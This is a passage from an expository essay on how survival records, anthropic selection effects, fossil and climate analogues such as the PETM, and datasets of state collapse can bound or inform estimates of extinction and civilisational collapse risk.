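Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it *m*. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − *m*)^*T*, which is very close to e^(−*mT*) when *m* is small. Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years. If *m* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion. If *m* were 1 in a million, it would be e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 is therefore very hard to believe, while 1 in a million remains plausible.

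Researchers set an upper limit on *m* by ruling out rates that would make survival too improbable. If the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of survival, the limit is the rate at which e^(−*mT*) equals 0.1, or 2.3 divided by *T*. If the threshold is one in a million, the limit is 13.8 divided by *T*. In both cases, doubling the length of the record halves the limit.

A threshold of 10 per cent means that humanity would be a tenth as likely to have survived with a risk at the limit as with a negligible risk. It is not the probability that the risk is above the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a high risk was to begin with, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high risk could reasonably go on expecting one.

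### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this method to put an upper limit on the estimated risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers might leave something out. Humanity's survival is evidence against a high risk from any natural danger that has been present all along, including those nobody has thought of. It is one of the few kinds of evidence that second-order uncertainty does not weaken.

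How much humanity's survival can show depends on when the record starts. The oldest known fossils of anatomically modern humans are about 200,000 years old, from Ethiopia, or about 315,000 years old if we count a fossil found more recently in Morocco, whose skull may have more primitive features. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried starting the record at the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, and at the origin of the genus *Homo*.

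| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit on annual risk at a 10% threshold | Limit at a one-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes from the shortest record it considers, 200,000 years of Homo sapiens, that the annual risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk over a century is about 0.1 per cent. If the risk varied over time, the same calculation limits its average.

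The figures for the whole genus are weaker evidence of how safe any one species was, because Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and other human species died out during those two million years while the genus survived.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with other evidence. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. Human species and their close relatives typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives one in about 30 million years. All these figures are consistent with the limits from our own species' record, although the highest mammal rate exceeds the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for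 the genus.

Very large volcanic eruptions evidently do not kill everyone, since one recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the limit of 1 in 87,000 would allow if each of them did. The largest eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and the genes of most great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time.

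### The anthropic shadow

Unlike a pump's failure, humanity's extinction would leave nobody to observe it, so a record of survival may be biased evidence about the risk. This possible bias is called an observation selection effect. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security", since observers always find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. They tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's late formation. If something often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so the Earth's lateness suggests that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

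*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to catastrophes that are not always fatal, using a model from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose that in some period a planet has a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on only 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants to study the geological record, 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance of one in two is 5.5 times as high as that record would suggest.

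If the chance of a catastrophe is *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*, the true chance is (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q* times the chance that survivors have one in their past. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They therefore do not accept the usual argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived cosmic rays, since a disaster would have left nobody to record it.

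Some researchers call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. They think it affects estimates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that these rely on the Earth's own record. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and the number they find doesn't depend on whether anyone survives on Earth.

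### How much difference the shadow could make

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias affected their limits. They assumed that the first humans could not study their past until some further development, such as language or writing, had occurred. If that development takes a long time, everyone who studies the past will find a long record of survival. The question is how long that record would be if the risk of extinction were high.

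In the simplest model, the development happens by chance and is equally likely in any year. If it took a million years on average but humans typically died out after a thousand, nearly all human species would disappear without studying anything. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually early, within about a thousand years, and would have a short past. A 200,000-year record is therefore still good evidence against a high risk. Even if the development is extraordinarily slow, the correction only raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

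The correction can be far larger if an early start is practically impossible. In the extreme case, if science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a survival record that long, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some luck. They also note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If some groups could be that far ahead of others, humanity as a whole could probably have developed faster than it did.

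### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no correction. He thinks the shadow seems convincing because of an analogy that holds only in some cases. If a net with six-inch holes catches only longer fish, the catch is no evidence about smaller ones, provided the size of the holes has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, Thomas argues, people could not have found an eruption in their past that wiped out humanity, but their existence is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

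In a longer version of the planet example, history has eleven periods and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of an eruption in each period is one in two on violent planets and one in eleven on quiet planets. The table gives the average outcome for 100,000 planets of each kind.

| | Violent planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
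| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 139 | 39,100 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the past | 54 | 3,855 |

If people live on a planet that has had exactly one eruption, the odds are about 70 to 1 that it is a quiet planet, where the true rate is the same as the rate they have observed. Of the planets that still have inhabitants, 39 per cent of the violent ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones have had exactly one eruption, which on its own favours a violent planet by about four to one. Survivors on violent planets see one eruption in eleven periods on average, 5.5 times fewer than the true rate would suggest, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But a quiet planet is also about 280 times as likely to have any survivors, and dividing 280 by four gives the odds of 70 to 1.

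Thomas therefore accuses Ćirković and colleagues of a form of base-rate neglect, like a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is. Their general formula seems to support him. It gives the chance that an observer survives *N* periods and sees *k* disasters as a constant times *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − *b*)^*k*, where *a* is the chance of a disaster in each period and *b* is the chance that a disaster is fatal. For a given *N* and *k*, this is highest when *a* equals the observed frequency, *k*/*N*, however deadly the disasters are.

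Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She can study Earth's eruptions without any selection effect, so she estimates their rate in the ordinary way. A person on Earth who knows the same geology has the same evidence, so he should reach the same estimate. Thomas thinks what matters is what his evidence supports, even though he could not have seen a different outcome. Crisford (2022) had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* about a planet where catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. People there who still see a blue sky will tend to have had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they know their planet's history, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

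Thomas applies the same reasoning to the 2019 calculation. Its correction for bias assumes that humans developed science and uses only the additional evidence from the length of their record. But humans had to survive to develop science, so its development is evidence too. The chance that they survive for *T* years and develop science within that time is e^(−*mT*) multiplied by the chance that survivors develop it by then. If natural hazards do not affect how fast science develops, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assumed, the second factor is the same for every value of *m* and does not affect the comparison. The original limits therefore still hold, even if science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop.

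He acknowledges that his argument relies on a contested principle. People normally match their confidence in an outcome to its known chance, so they are 50 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads. Some philosophers instead start with a person who does not yet know who they are or when they live, and treat that person as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. A random pick is unlikely to be among the earliest members of a huge population, so this approach can favour hypotheses on which humanity ends soon. This reasoning, known as the doomsday argument, is itself very controversial. But it would be a separate reason for pessimism, and it would apply equally to the observer on Mars, who could have watched the Earth's people die out.

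Later work has continued to move away from treating observers as a special case. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that the same selection problems arise for any set of things, whether or not they can observe anything. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) keeps the random pick but combines it with the chance that a person with exactly these memories exists. It gives the example of a prisoner who knows that she was born in Wales but doesn't know whether Wales has more people than the United States. If she starts out 50 per cent confident that Wales is larger, learning that she was born there should raise this to 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, someone who has survived a danger has some evidence that a large share of people survive it. Brewer and colleagues argue that any large enough population can be used for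 the random pick without affecting the important conclusions, but they leave the formal theory for later.

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and infers that a catastrophe capable of sterilising the Earth may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action, such as modest warming, could set it off. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival does not support this idea, which would have to rest on evidence about the climate. Thomas has the stronger argument, at least about models like these. The dispute hardly matters for the limits on natural extinction, because the correction is small in most of the 2019 models.

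### Eighty years instead of 200,000

The length of the record matters far more. Nuclear weapons and many of the institutions that connect the world economy date from the 1940s. With the same 10 per cent threshold, 80 years of survival gives a limit of 2.3 divided by 80, or about 1 in 35 a year. This limit is 2,500 times weaker than 1 in 87,000 because the record is 2,500 times shorter. A risk of 1 in 35 a year would mean about a 94 per cent chance of failure within a century.

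That is only an upper limit. The short record is consistent with a high risk but does not show that there is one. If the risk were 1 in 35 million a year, surviving for 80 years would have been almost certain. If it were 1 in 35 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in ten. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only ten to one, which a modest amount of other evidence could outweigh.

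Some formulas turn a record without failures into a single estimate, which is easier to misread. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses one that sets the annual probability at 1 divided by three times the number of years survived. For 200,000 years it gives about 1 in 600,000, and for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and the paper, about 1 in 230. It would give the same figure for the microwave oven, also invented in 1945, because it uses only the length of the record. The difference between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they say this judgement is more speculative and support it with separate evidence, such as President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962.

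The starting date is also much harder to choose for a civilisation than for a species. If the worldwide system began in 1866, with the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable, the limit is about 1 in 70 a year. If it began when businesses moved onto the internet in the mid-1990s, the limit is about 1 in 13. This is the reference class problem again, and each new technology may be a reason to count from a later date.

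### When the risk has not stayed constant

Baum argues that the longer record does not settle the question even for natural hazards, because the calculation assumes a constant risk. He accepts that the hazards themselves have probably changed little, since it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids had become more frequent just as people began to build cities. But these hazards now threaten a civilisation that did not exist for most of that record.

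A solar storm disrupted telegraphs in 1859, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Researchers have found signs of more extreme solar events in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. Humanity survived all three, but it did not depend on power grids then.

Every few years or decades, a small asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear weapon. Such an explosion could not have threatened early humans as a species, but today a government might mistake it for an attack. Baum counted seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space prompted some kind of military reaction. A volcanic eruption beside the Strait of Malacca, or in Taiwan, might once have been a local disaster, but it could now block a major shipping route or cut off much of the world's supply of computer chips.

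The risk from disease is even harder to judge from the record. A deadly infection might have killed one isolated group of early humans and died out with them, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. The same infection could now travel round the world in days. Humanity could therefore have survived many outbreaks that would be far more dangerous today, although modern medicine offsets some of that danger.

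Baum also objects that the 2019 result concerns only extinction, when a collapse of civilisation might matter nearly as much. People have had civilisation for only about 10,000 years. For the other 190,000 years of human existence there was nothing to collapse, so asteroids large enough to ruin a modern society but too small to kill everyone could have struck many times, and humanity would still have survived.

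Baum represents the importance of collapse with a number, *w*, the expected long-term loss from a collapse divided by the expected long-term loss from extinction. If survivors almost always rebuild, *w* is close to zero, and a limit on extinction risk covers most of the long-term danger. If they often fail to rebuild, *w* may be large, and the limit leaves out much of that danger. Baum does not estimate *w* and notes that researchers have no data on it.

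### What the long record still rules out

Baum and Snyder-Beattie disagree less than they might seem to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Baum accepts that the long record makes a common natural hazard that nobody could survive very unlikely. The only unsurvivable natural hazard he knows of is a nearby stellar explosion, with an estimated chance of about three in a billion each year. For everything else, he calls deep history "at most a weak source of information".

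This seems right for collapse but too sweeping for extinction. To kill everyone, an eruption would have to starve herders, fishers and subsistence farmers as well as people in cities, and far more people now live in these ways, in more places, than were alive at the time of Toba. A power grid failure would be a disaster for those who depend on the grid, but it would not make people in a remote fishing village much more vulnerable to cold than their ancestors were. In Baum's example of how this could change, nobody farms for subsistence any longer, so a collapse that left subsistence farming as the only way to live might kill everyone.

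The limits on past natural risk can also help where modern life has made a natural risk worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for this to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 using their most cautious limit, or at least 870 using the record of the whole genus. Air travel and crowded cities might have done this, but anyone making the claim needs to explain how. There is no such baseline for the collapse of worldwide civilisation, because worldwide civilisation did not exist until recently.

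## What the fossil and geological record can show

Rocks and fossils hold evidence of disruptions far larger than any that people have lived through. Five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years each wiped out more than three quarters of all species. They affected the whole planet, as a failure of worldwide civilisation would, but they are partial analogues at best because the species involved did not depend on systems such as trade and banking.

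The extinction that ended the Cretaceous period has the clearest modern parallel. Debris from the asteroid blocked sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and soot from a nuclear war might do something similar. People depend on plants as much as dinosaurs did, but they can store grain, change crops and ration food.

### Food webs before the asteroid

Mitchell, Roopnarine and Angielczyk (2012), in *Late Cretaceous restructuring of terrestrial communities facilitated the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, asked whether North American animal communities had become more fragile before the asteroid struck. They reconstructed the food webs (who ate whom) at 17 fossil sites, seven from the last two million years before the impact and ten from the 13 million years before that.

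Nobody knows exactly what most of these animals ate, so the team modelled every plausible diet. The University of Chicago's *Ancient ecosystem's vulnerability to catastrophe contributed to dinosaur extinction* gives the example of *Tyrannosaurus*, which might eat only *Triceratops* in one run, only duck-billed dinosaurs in another and both in a third. The team used modern food webs to estimate how specialised animals tend to be and how body size relates to population size. They then took a large sample of the possible webs for each site, cut back the plants and counted the animal species that died out as plant-eaters starved, followed by their predators. Ecologists call these losses secondary extinctions.

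The later communities lost more species for the same loss of plants, and collapsed at a lower level of plant loss. Mitchell and colleagues trace the difference to changes in a few important groups, including large plant-eating dinosaurs and small mammals. They suggest that the drying up of a shallow sea across North America was one of the main causes of those changes.

Such a difference in the state of the system matters most when a disaster is of moderate size. Suppose that an older community collapses if it loses 60 per cent of its plant growth, and a younger one if it loses 50 per cent. A disaster that removes 55 per cent destroys only the younger community, while one that removes 30 per cent destroys neither and one that removes 90 per cent destroys both. The real impact was probably near the top of the range, because the models suggest that it would almost certainly have caused a mass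 extinction even if it had come millions of years earlier, though probably a milder one in North America.

Mitchell also found no sign that the last dinosaur communities were about to collapse on their own. Without the asteroid, they might have carried on successfully. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh overstate this study's findings when they cite it as suggesting that communities "must" already have lost resilience before an asteroid could cause such a catastrophe. The study shows only that earlier changes made the damage worse. Even so, the dinosaur communities are an example of a system becoming more vulnerable while it continued to work normally.

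### How far to trust the models

Roopnarine, who developed the simulation, claims only that one community was more fragile than another. The team used the same assumptions at every site, so the differences between sites come from the fossils. An estimate of how much damage one community could withstand would depend much more on the assumptions.

Researchers have used food webs to estimate how much plant food disappeared in South Africa at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. The simplest test removes some species from a food web and tracks which others die out as a result. *The six degrees of responsible science*, from the California Academy of Sciences, notes that people have tested the internet and airline networks in the same way. For the South African animals, the test implied that almost all plant food must have disappeared, but the researchers distrusted this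 result because it disagreed with the geological record. Angielczyk, Roopnarine and Wang (2005), in *Modeling The Role Of Primary Productivity Disruption In End-Permian Extinctions, Karoo Basin*, estimated that a shutdown of 69 to 87 per cent of plants and other primary producers would account for the extinctions, depending on the model's settings.

They could reject the simpler test because they knew roughly how the real event had turned out. Dunhill, Zarzyczny and colleagues (2024) had the same advantage when they studied an extinction in the Jurassic seas in *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event*. They simulated different initial losses and compared the predicted survivors with the fossils of the animals that actually survived. Someone who models the failure of today's power grids and ports has no such record to compare with.

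A later study of the Cretaceous used a different method, and its results partly matched those of the first. García-Girón, Chiarenza and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in food webs and niche stability shaped survivorship and extinction*, sorted more than 1,600 fossil finds from western North America into groups by size, habitat and diet. They inferred a link between two groups if the make-up of both varied together from site to site. Of 105 possible links, they found 43 in the earlier period and 34 in the last six million years before the impact. But the range of habitats that dinosaurs used hardly changed, which counts against the idea of a long decline. Many small animals, including most mammals, were already spreading into more habitats, and this may have helped them survive.

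In this case, the food webs with fewer links seem to have been more fragile, whereas the usual worry about civilisation is that it has too many links. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review, reports that ecologists still disagree about whether simple or complex communities are more prone to cascades. It also reports that models in which plant growth collapses tend to predict the loss of small species, yet some groups mainly lost their large species at the end of the Cretaceous, where the evidence for such a collapse is strongest. Food webs therefore cannot settle whether a more connected economy is safer, and counting links does not distinguish those that bring help from those that spread harm.

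The effect of extinctions also depends on which species a community loses. *After the mammoths*, a review of the large mammals that died out around the end of the last ice age, notes that big animals have more feeding links per species than small ones. Their extinction therefore removed more of the food web than the number of lost species would suggest. Mammal food webs in Spain and Portugal had resisted secondary extinctions for 850,000 years, but the loss of large animals in the last 12,000 years still altered them.

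### The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum

Climate change builds up over decades, so the asteroid is a poor analogue for it. Geologists more often use the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), a period of severe warming about 56 million years ago. According to *Loss of vegetation functions during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, several thousand billion tonnes of carbon entered the atmosphere and oceans, and the world warmed by 5 to 6 °C. Both figures are comparable to those in scenarios of future human emissions. The hot phase lasted 100,000 to 170,000 years, and the recovery took at least another 50,000.

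The rate of release is harder to establish, because a layer of mud does not directly show when it was laid down. In *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years*, Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos (2016) got around this by comparing two chemical signals in a sediment core from Millville, New Jersey, one recording the release of carbon and the other the warming. Oceans heat up slowly, so if the carbon had been released very fast, the warming signal would lag behind the carbon signal.

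The 25 centimetres of core that cover the start of the event show no lag between carbon release and warming of more than two samples, or about half a centimetre. If the release had taken 2,000 years, half a centimetre would represent about 38 years. A climate model gave a lag of about 135 years for a release that fast, which would have shown up in the core. The model and the core agree only if the release took at least 4,000 years. Dividing an estimated 2,500 to 4,500 billion tonnes of carbon by 4,000 years gives at most 0.6 to 1.1 billion tonnes a year. People released about 10 billion tonnes in 2014, and at that rate it would take 250 to 450 years to release the estimated total.

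Other estimates don't differ enough to change the comparison. *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2025) reports a published range of 0.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes a year. Nelissen, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, say the onset may have taken as little as 1,000 years. Even at that speed, a release of 4,500 billion tonnes would average 4.5 billion a year, less than half the present rate.

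Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Massive release of predominantly magmatic carbon drove an Early Jurassic hyperthermal*, extend the comparison to older events.

| Event | Million years ago | Carbon released per year, in billions of tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| End-Permian extinction | 252 | about 5 |
| Early Jurassic warming | 183 | up to 0.16 in the main simulation |
| PETM | 56 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Human emissions | present | about 10 to 11 |

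The Jurassic event released about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon, several times the usual estimates for the start of the PETM, but it did so very slowly. An event can therefore match today's emissions in total size and still be a poor guide to the effects of releasing carbon quickly.

### Few extinctions, but lost forests

The PETM disrupted plant life on land, although Zeebe and colleagues describe its extinctions as relatively limited. Nelissen and colleagues studied pollen and spores in a finely layered core from the sea floor off Norway. Before the carbon release, conifers dominated the nearby land. Within 300 years of its start, conifer pollen had fallen from more than 100,000 grains per gram of sediment to fewer than 200, and ferns made up about 40 per cent of the pollen and spores. Charcoal suggests more wildfires, and other remains point to flooding and erosion. Cores from the North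 Sea, Spitsbergen, the eastern United States and southern Australia also show a surge of ferns at about that time. The disturbance lasted for thousands of years.

A species counts as surviving in the fossil record if a small population persists somewhere and later spreads again. Farmers cannot wait thousands of years for a forest or soil to recover. So a low extinction count is some evidence about whether humans would survive similar warming, but very weak evidence about whether their food supply would.

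Zeebe and colleagues expect future extinctions to substantially exceed those of the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, since many species will not be able to adapt to such fast change. This is a sensible use of an imperfect analogue, because a carbon release of the same size but ten times faster should do at least as much harm, provided that speed only makes things worse. The argument applies less well to a future in which people stop burning fossil fuels early, because the total release would be much smaller.

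Researchers are also still revising their account of where the carbon went. In a simulation by Nelissen and colleagues, halving plant growth on land moved about 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon from plants and soils into the air, which made the warming worse. *Enhanced marine burial of terrestrial organic carbon through the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, also from 2026, found an opposing effect, in which erosion carried so much plant and soil carbon into coastal seas that its burial there could increase 10- to 50-fold. Climate simulations of the period leave this effect out.

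### Climates with no analogue

Forecasts of how living things will respond to a new climate usually rely on where they live now. In a 2007 article, *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises*, the ecologists John Williams and Stephen Jackson explained why this may fail. A no-analogue climate is unlike any in the set chosen for comparison, and a no-analogue community is a mixture of species unlike any in its comparison set. Towards the end of the last ice age, for example, spruce in parts of North America grew among ash and other broadleaved trees in combinations that no longer exist. The climates there also had no modern match, with larger differences between summer and winter. A model fitted only to today's forests would have been based on no examples of such conditions.

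A future climate unlike any today may resemble one from the distant past. Burke, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates*, searched for matches in six periods, from the hot early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, to the middle of the twentieth century. For every period, past and future, they used climate models to estimate each land location's average temperature and rainfall in December to February and in June to August. For each location in each decade from 2020 to 2280, they looked for the most similar climate anywhere on land in any of the six periods.

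They measured similarity with the Mahalanobis distance. If *a* is the list of four averages for a past climate and *b* the list for a future one, they calculated (*b* − *a*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*b* − *a*), where *S* records how much the four averages vary and how closely they vary together. If the averages varied independently, the formula would square each difference, divide the square by the variance (the square of the typical spread) and add up the results. A difference of 4 °C where the typical spread is 2 °C would contribute 4, and a difference of 30 millimetres of rain where the spread is 30 would contribute 1. Places with warm winters also tend to have warm summers, so the full formula gives less weight to differences that usually occur together.

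To set a cut-off, Burke and colleagues measured how far the climates of 1970 to 2000 were from their closest pre-industrial matches. They called a future climate no-analogue if it was further from its closest match than 99 per cent of the 1970 to 2000 climates were from theirs.

With moderate emissions, the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, was the most common match by 2040 and remained so. With very high emissions, the Eocene became the most common match by about 2140. Even with those emissions, only 2.1 per cent of land had a no-analogue climate in 2100, and 8.7 per cent in 2280, mostly in hot, wet places such as South-East Asia and northern Australia. The 2280 figure ranged from about 5 to 15 per cent across the three climate models.

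Earlier studies had found far more novelty because they compared future climates only with recent weather records. The share of no-analogue climates therefore depends on how far back the comparison goes, which is a form of the reference class problem. A match from three million years ago is useful to biologists, since every living species has ancestors that survived the Pliocene, but less useful to wheat farmers or drainage engineers, because agriculture is only several thousand years old.

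The four averages also leave out storms, droughts and the speed of change, so a place may closely match the Pliocene in all four and still be changing much faster than it did then. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that speed is a key difference, and that the best-established parallels for this century's rate of warming are abrupt shifts around the North Atlantic during the last ice age.

### Choosing an analogue for a particular question

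*Warm climates of the past* gives criteria for choosing a past period that could show where the climate would settle if carbon dioxide stayed high. The period should be less than about five million years old, so that the continents were nearly where they are now. It should also be more than a million years old, because ice cores show that carbon dioxide never rose far above its pre-industrial level in the last million years. One short stretch of the Pliocene, about 3.3 million years ago, fits these criteria well. It would be a partial analogue for the climate once it has settled, but not for how it changes before then.

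Even this period does not suit every question. *Cold spells over Greenland during the mid-Pliocene Warm Period*, from 2025, argues that the period cannot be a genuine analogue for Greenland's ice. The tilt of the Earth's axis varied less then, which kept summer sunlight in the far north weak overall, and those conditions will not return for several hundred thousand years. The Eocene is unsuitable too, because the land around Greenland was arranged differently.

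Scientists can still learn from a warm period that is a poor match for the future. *Don't Forget the Past!*, from 2026, describes how they compare past temperatures with past carbon dioxide levels to estimate how much warming a doubling of the gas causes. They also run climate models on ancient conditions and check the results against evidence from rocks. A model that cannot reproduce the Eocene climate is probably missing something that would matter in a much hotter future. Using the deep past this way seems safer than predicting the future directly from one old climate.

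### Gaps in the record

Geological dating is much too coarse for most questions about civilisation. At Millville, mud built up at about six centimetres per thousand years, so the eight decades since the first nuclear weapons would fill half a centimetre, or two of the samples that Zeebe and colleagues used. They could not rule out bursts of carbon shorter than about 40 years. Dates for the Jurassic event are uncertain by 119,000 years either way, and lining up the records differently within that range reduces the share of the carbon that likely came from volcanoes.

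Preservation is also uneven. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* acknowledges that most of the latest Cretaceous fossils come from the northern continents. A specialist at the University of Lausanne, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on newly dated fossil beds in New Mexico, pointed out that the beds contain fairly diverse dinosaurs from only about 340,000 years before the impact. The food-web result does not depend on a worldwide decline, but it applies only to North America.

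The record also contains only five large mass extinctions. They differed in their causes, their speed, the position of the continents and the kinds of animals alive at the time, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of each factor.

More fossils would help with all of this, but they could not show how human responses would affect survival, which is the largest gap. The ecological communities in the fossil record had nothing like trade, institutions or deliberate planning. After a loss of sunlight, people might kill livestock to save feed, share their grain and send food to regions where crops had failed, or they might hoard, ban exports and fight. The number who survived would depend heavily on which they did.

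## What the collapse of past societies can show

Past societies had trade, institutions and planning, which the animals in the fossil record lacked, and many still collapsed. Historians and archaeologists can compare hundreds of cases, whereas geologists have only five large mass extinctions. But what historians and archaeologists can learn from these cases depends on how they define collapse.

### Fallen states and surviving people

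The anthropologist Joseph Tainter wrote in 1988 that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse* reproduces this widely used definition. According to Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023), a complex society usually has social ranks, specialised occupations and an elite that regulates political and economic life. Tainter's definition does not refer to deaths, so a kingdom that loses its court, tax collectors and scribes within a generation has collapsed even if every farmer survives.

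Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, lost much of its population in the ninth century. Some scholars see this as the end of a civilisation and blame drought and war. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, point out that other towns in the region, including some in the driest parts of the valley, grew as Monte Albán shrank. The local Zapotec language and many religious customs survive. Hoyer and colleagues think that many residents left as the rulers became richer and more powerful.

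In the 1590s, by contrast, the Ottoman Empire suffered the worst drought in its history, along with rebellion, famine and disease. Parts of the empire lost half their people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state survived. A list of fallen states would include Monte Albán but omit this crisis, even though it must have killed far more people.

Some disagreements about collapse are partly about what the word means. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that ancient civilisations do not collapse, if collapse means the complete end of a political system and its culture. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, the archaeologist Cline (2024) replies that the Mycenaeans in Greece and the Hittites in what is now Turkey did collapse in this sense, although he accepts that traces of both continued.

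*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp believes it is the largest list of state lifespans. An end date marks a significant change in a state's form, function or independence, such as the ruin of a whole society, a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Kemp left out 30 societies because experts disagreed about their dates or because it was unclear whether they were states, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), three of the most famous examples of collapse. A count of collapses based on the list would therefore omit these well-known cases and include many events that few people would call a collapse.

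### Whether states grow weaker with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used these dates to test whether old states are more likely to end than young ones. They analysed 324 pre-modern states from MOROS and, according to the website Resilience, 291 societies from Seshat, a database of world history. They used survival analysis, which measures what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. If the risk of ending does not change with age, a 200-year-old state is no more likely to end in the next decade than a 20-year-old one, which is what an earlier study of 42 empires had found.

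Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Very few people therefore live past 100, whereas some states last far longer than most. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality or growing complexity might weaken states over time, but the dates alone cannot show which is responsible. The two databases gave similar results, but Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent databases.

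The pattern might also come from gaps in the historical record. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state that lasted only a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may treat a brief state as an interlude, as with the eleven-year English Commonwealth. Seshat's researchers mostly recorded societies at 100-year intervals, so they could easily miss one that began and ended between two recording dates.

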